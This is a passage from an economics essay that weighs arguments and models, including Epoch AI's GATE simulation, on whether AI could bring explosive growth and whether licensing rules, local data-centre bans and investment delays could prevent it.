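Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI workers prove much less useful than the growth models imply. If they do, each of the five more plausible objections has a 50% chance of succeeding, and each of the other four has a 14% chance. If they don't, the chances are 10% and 2%. The averages over both cases are 20% and 5%, the same figures that earlier gave a 27% chance that none succeeds when the objections were independent. With the correlation, that chance rises to 41%, because the successes are concentrated in the case where AI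 disappoints. So a moderate correlation is enough to get from the ratings to Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict of "about as likely as not". But they don't estimate the strength of the correlation, and the result depends heavily on it.

Clancy thinks obstacles too weak to block explosive growth alone could be enough together. Neither calculation really captures this, because Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether each objection could block it alone. Besiroglu puts the point where bottlenecks become serious at 25% of tasks. If licensing kept people in 8% of tasks, customers' preferences in another 8% and a lack of data in a further 9%, the total would reach 25%, though no single obstacle would come close. Erdil and Besiroglu think people might insist on human providers for 5% to 10% of tasks. The total would be smaller if the obstacles overlapped, as they would where patients want a human doctor and the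 law also requires one. Settling the matter would require counting the tasks that each obstacle protects, which neither side does.

Clancy also suggests that solving old problems may create new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate how often this happens to growth. They say growth rates have risen by about one and a half orders of magnitude (roughly thirtyfold) since the agricultural era, and that one new bottleneck, population growth, appeared along the way. They then apply a version of Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating how likely something is from how often it has happened before:

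1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

This is the chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rises tenfold again. They call it a naive "outside view", an estimate from the historical record alone. Their final estimate is substantially lower, at "unlikely", partly because they find land, energy and capital less restrictive than the growth model would need, and partly because a rapid build-up of digital workers could bring explosive growth anyway. One past event is weak evidence for any rate, and if historians counted two past bottlenecks, the same rule would give 64%.

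### Early evidence from 2026

Existing law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A 2024 Utah law permits temporary waivers for companies testing AI, and in January 2026 the state used it to let the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions with AI.

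The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started and in April urged the state to suspend it immediately. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). In October, Utah let another company's AI write new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The waiver allowing this lasts twelve months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

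Utah relaxed a licensing rule before AI had brought any large economic gain, and kept the waiver in place when the state's own medical board objected. That counts against Clancy's suggestion that political pressure depends on very powerful AI. But the pilot is tiny. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about eight a day, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The pilot can't show how quickly states would act if AI could do a doctor's whole job, when both the gains and the number of doctors with a reason to resist would be much larger.

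Clancy expected old rules to loosen slowly, but American voters added new ones for data centres. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*), approving measures that included five full bans and twelve partial ones. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and several towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

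Such votes tend to take place where people already object, so 40 out of 41 is weak evidence of opinion across the country. A poll that Trapnell cites is better evidence for Ohio, where it found that 71% of residents favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. But a local ban mostly sends developers elsewhere, and it can't limit national capacity unless enough places adopt one. If far more capable AI required far more data centres, many more towns would face the same choice, though developers could also afford to offer them more.

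So far the opposition hasn't stopped a boom in data-centre construction. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that the boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Those imports still count towards GWP as other countries' output.

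Furman estimates the effect of spending on AI and leaves out productivity gains from using it, which he calls "debatable and not large". At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues studied adoption more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They found that businesses were taking up AI quickly, but most still used it lightly or not at all, and its effect on national productivity was small. But they also report that the models are improving steadily and can complete longer and longer software tasks.

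Clancy's diffusion lags would produce a gap like this between what AI can do and what it has done for the economy. But the gap is weak evidence against Besiroglu, because he expects explosive growth only after AI can do the great majority of the work people do.

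## How much restriction it would take: the calculations and the GATE model

Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula to argue that growth could be explosive even if people kept a sizeable share of tasks. They present this argument as a worst case, in which AI never takes over every task, and consider it less robust than their other arguments for explosive growth. But it applies more directly to licensing than the rest of their paper does, because the result is the same whether a task stays with people for legal or technical reasons.

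### When people keep some of the tasks

The formula treats the economy as a large number of equally important tasks. If x is the amount of work that goes into a task, output is:

Y = A × (average of x^ρ across all tasks)^(1/ρ)

A is productivity. The substitution parameter ρ measures how well more output from one task makes up for less from another. Here ρ is negative, and a more negative value means a tighter bottleneck. For example, unlimited work on half the tasks, with no change in the other half, doubles output if ρ is −1 but raises it by only 41% if ρ is −2.

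Suppose x is 1 in every task at first, so output is A. AI then makes work abundant in every task except a share f, which people keep. Because ρ is negative, x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows, so the abundant tasks drop out of the average. The tasks people keep contribute f × x^ρ, so output is A × f^(1/ρ) × x, where x is the amount of work in each of those tasks.

If the workers whom AI replaces can't move into the remaining tasks, x stays at 1 there and output rises by a factor of f^(1/ρ). If they all move, each remaining task gets 1/f times as many workers, and the factor becomes:

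f^(1/ρ) × 1/f = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

In each cell below, the first figure applies if workers can't move and the second if they can:

| Share of tasks people keep (f) | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 or 350 | 10 or 100 | 3 or 32 |
| 25% | 8 or 34 | 4 or 16 | 2 or 8 |
| 50% | 3 or 6 | 2 or 4 | 1.4 or 2.8 |

Erdil and Besiroglu's table of results uses only the higher figures, but licensing is a reason to favour the lower ones. A medical licence keeps out unlicensed people as well as AI, so an accountant who loses work to software can't start treating patients without years of training. If customers prefer a human waiter, the accountant can apply for that job right away. Reserving a given share of tasks for humans therefore limits growth more when the law does it than when customers do.

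Reality would probably lie between the two figures. With f at 25% and ρ at −2, output doubles if nobody can enter the reserved professions and quadruples if those professions double in size. Output also rises in proportion to how much each licensed worker gets done, so if the law let these workers use AI and they got five times as much done, output would be five times higher again. The wording of a rule could therefore matter as much as the number of jobs it covers.

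The value of ρ is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu take a plausible range of −1.2 to −0.14 from a review of US studies, and consider −2 pessimistic. However, those studies measured how easily the economy substitutes machines for workers, which is different from how well one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, such as bookkeeping for surgery.

The formula also overstates the gains because it assumes AI supplies unlimited work on the tasks it takes over. If AI supplied only ten times as much work on those tasks as people used to, the 100-fold gain in the table would shrink to tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this problem, and estimate that all the computing hardware that existed when they wrote could run at most 100 million digital workers. They also acknowledge that they have no good evidence about f, and that nothing in this argument rules out 25% or more.

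### How quickly the gains arrive

At 30% growth a year, output rises 8-fold in about 8 years and 100-fold in about 17.5. Growth would average 11% a year if the 8-fold rise took 20 years, and 12% if the 100-fold rise took 40.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw opposite conclusions from the same values, f = 25% and ρ = −2, because of timing. In discussing customers' preferences, they say these values would still allow explosive growth if the gain came in less than a decade. But they find it "quite plausible" that the same values would prevent explosive growth when they discuss AI that nobody can trust to work unsupervised.

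Clancy's threshold in the debate, ten years at 20%, multiplies output per person by 6.2. If the total gain from automation is smaller than that, growth can't be explosive however fast companies adopt AI. The formula therefore implies a minimum share of tasks that the law would have to reserve:

| | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers can move | 49% | 40% | 30% |
| Displaced workers can't move | 31% | 16% | 3% |

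Neither side in the dispute gives these figures, and they leave out growth from other sources. If AI also speeds up research, A rises and the law would have to reserve more work. The amount the law would have to protect varies widely across the table, from perhaps a few licensed professions in one corner to half of all work in the opposite corner.

Reserving tasks is a weaker defence against explosive growth as the paper defines it, because a single year of growth above 30% counts. Even if output could only double in total, it could still grow that fast for a year. Preventing this would also require slow AI adoption in the industries that the law leaves open.

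The formula also implies that if automation continued at a constant pace, growth would be much faster near the end. Suppose ρ is −1, workers can move, and engineers automate one percentage point of all tasks each year. Annual growth starts at 2% and is still only 4% when half the tasks remain. It passes 30% as the remaining share falls from 8% to 7%. But if the law permanently reserves a tenth of all tasks for humans, growth peaks at 21%, after which automation stops adding to it.

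The faster automation happens, the more tasks the law would have to reserve for humans to prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think technical difficulties could stretch automation over 30 or 40 years at most, or roughly 3% of all tasks a year. At that pace, growth would stay below 30% only if the law reserved about 21% of tasks.

### Delays in investment

Money also takes time to turn into working machines. Erdil and Besiroglu add this to a model in which all output comes from capital. Without delays, the economy grows at a rate of As, where A is now the yearly output from a dollar of capital and s is the share of output that people save. With delays, the long-run rate is:

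growth rate = (−η + √(η² + 4Asη)) / 2

Here η measures how quickly actual investment catches up with savings, and 1/η is the typical delay in years. Suppose As is 0.4 a year, so that growth would be 40% without delays:

| Typical delay | Growth rate, continuously compounded | Increase from one year to the next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 49% |
| One year | 31% | 36% |
| Two years | 26% | 30% |
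| Five years | 20% | 22% |

Erdil and Besiroglu expect delays of a few years, and think the effect can be "safely ignored" because A and s are so uncertain. That seems too relaxed, since a two-year delay is enough in this example to bring growth down to the threshold.

Slow planning permission fits the model if developers eventually get to build everything they apply for. A ban on AI surgeons doesn't fit, because savings could never be turned into AI surgeons, however long the wait. An office that can process only a fixed number of applications a year doesn't fit either, because the model's delay stays the same length however much the economy invests, while the office's queue would keep growing.

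### How GATE works

*GATE* (2025) combines many of these pieces in a simulation of the world economy. Investment pays for AI chips and for research into better hardware and software. Both increase the supply of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for software improvements so that one unit always provides the same AI capability. Some of this compute trains models that can do more tasks, and some runs those models as digital workers. Output rises, and the economy invests part of the increase in more AI.

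A single imaginary planner makes every decision, including how much the world saves and which tasks the digital workers do. The planner aims to maximise the long-run welfare of a typical household.

With GATE's default settings, expanding the world's stock of AI chips at 100% a year costs ten times as much as buying the same chips without rushing. The model's builders based the time scale partly on 635 chip factories, which typically took around two years from the start of construction to production. GATE is also conservative in holding productivity outside AI constant. In the model, AI adds workers but doesn't speed up research in medicine or engineering, so the research feedback central to Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is mostly missing.

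In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year even when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year at some point between 50% and 70% automation. Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had expected bottlenecks between tasks to matter more.

With its default settings, the model predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why actual investment is so much lower, including that investors expect regulation to limit the use of AI or governments to tax the profits heavily, but they can't tell which matters most.

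Users can choose more cautious assumptions in the model: that research is less productive, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that workers can never change tasks. With all three on, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho take this as a reason to consider explosive growth more likely, though they advise only moderate confidence.

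But in GATE, automation always reaches 100% eventually if AI gets enough effective compute. In one version, investors fear that automation will stall at 30% of tasks, but they are always wrong. Preventing workers from changing tasks represents how licensing keeps people out of occupations, but not how it keeps AI out, because AI still enters every occupation in the end.

The earlier formula can be used to estimate roughly what a lasting limit would do. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65 and workers free to move, automating 30% of tasks multiplies output by at most 2.5, enough for about five years of 20% growth. If the law stopped automation there, any further growth would have to come from something else.

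### Policies GATE can and cannot test

GATE lets users cap the size of training runs or tax AI hardware. Above a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If automation begins at 10^28 effective FLOP and finishes at 10^36, a cap at 10^32 stops it halfway, after four of the eight tenfold increases.

This works only if the cap covers everything that makes a model more capable. If it covers training alone, developers can compensate by running a smaller model for longer on each problem. With GATE's default settings, this can add as much as two and a half steps, so automation would stop about four-fifths of the way, although the extra tasks would be expensive to run.

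Better software also weakens a legal cap that counts ordinary FLOP. GATE's default ceiling for software progress is a ten-thousand-fold gain in efficiency. With that gain, a limit of 10^28 ordinary FLOP would allow 10^32 effective FLOP.

GATE has no equivalent setting for laws that reserve occupations for people. The GATE paper gives lawyers and judges as examples and leaves such rules to future releases. According to Epoch AI's documentation, tasks in the model differ only in how much computation AI needs to learn and perform them. A technically easy task such as renewing a prescription would presumably be among the first automated, regardless of medical licensing law.

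A user could try to represent an overloaded regulator with GATE's fixed input, which stands for land or natural resources and has no effect at the default settings. At the input's strongest setting, doubling all other inputs raises output by only 62%. A strict approval requirement would limit output even more, since a drug that is never approved adds nothing to sales however much the company spends developing it.

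Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE also leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy. Because one planner runs the whole world, the model has no professional associations to defend licensing laws and no holdout countries to undermine a ban. It therefore omits some of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument and most of Clancy's. GATE's forecasts support the claim that costly chip production and moderate bottlenecks between tasks would not by themselves prevent explosive growth if full automation is coming. They are not evidence that institutional obstacles are weak, because the model assumes most of those obstacles away.

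The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and strongly recommended publishing it. He objected to the fixed value of ρ because AI that helps experts today might supervise or replace them later, so the relationship between human and AI work could change completely during the period the model covers. Golub also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, which would make it more useful for judging policy.

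Golub also criticizes GATE for leaving out new tasks that automation might create, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. If regulators kept requiring those trials, faster drug discovery would increase the demand for human volunteers, and this bottleneck would tighten as AI improved.
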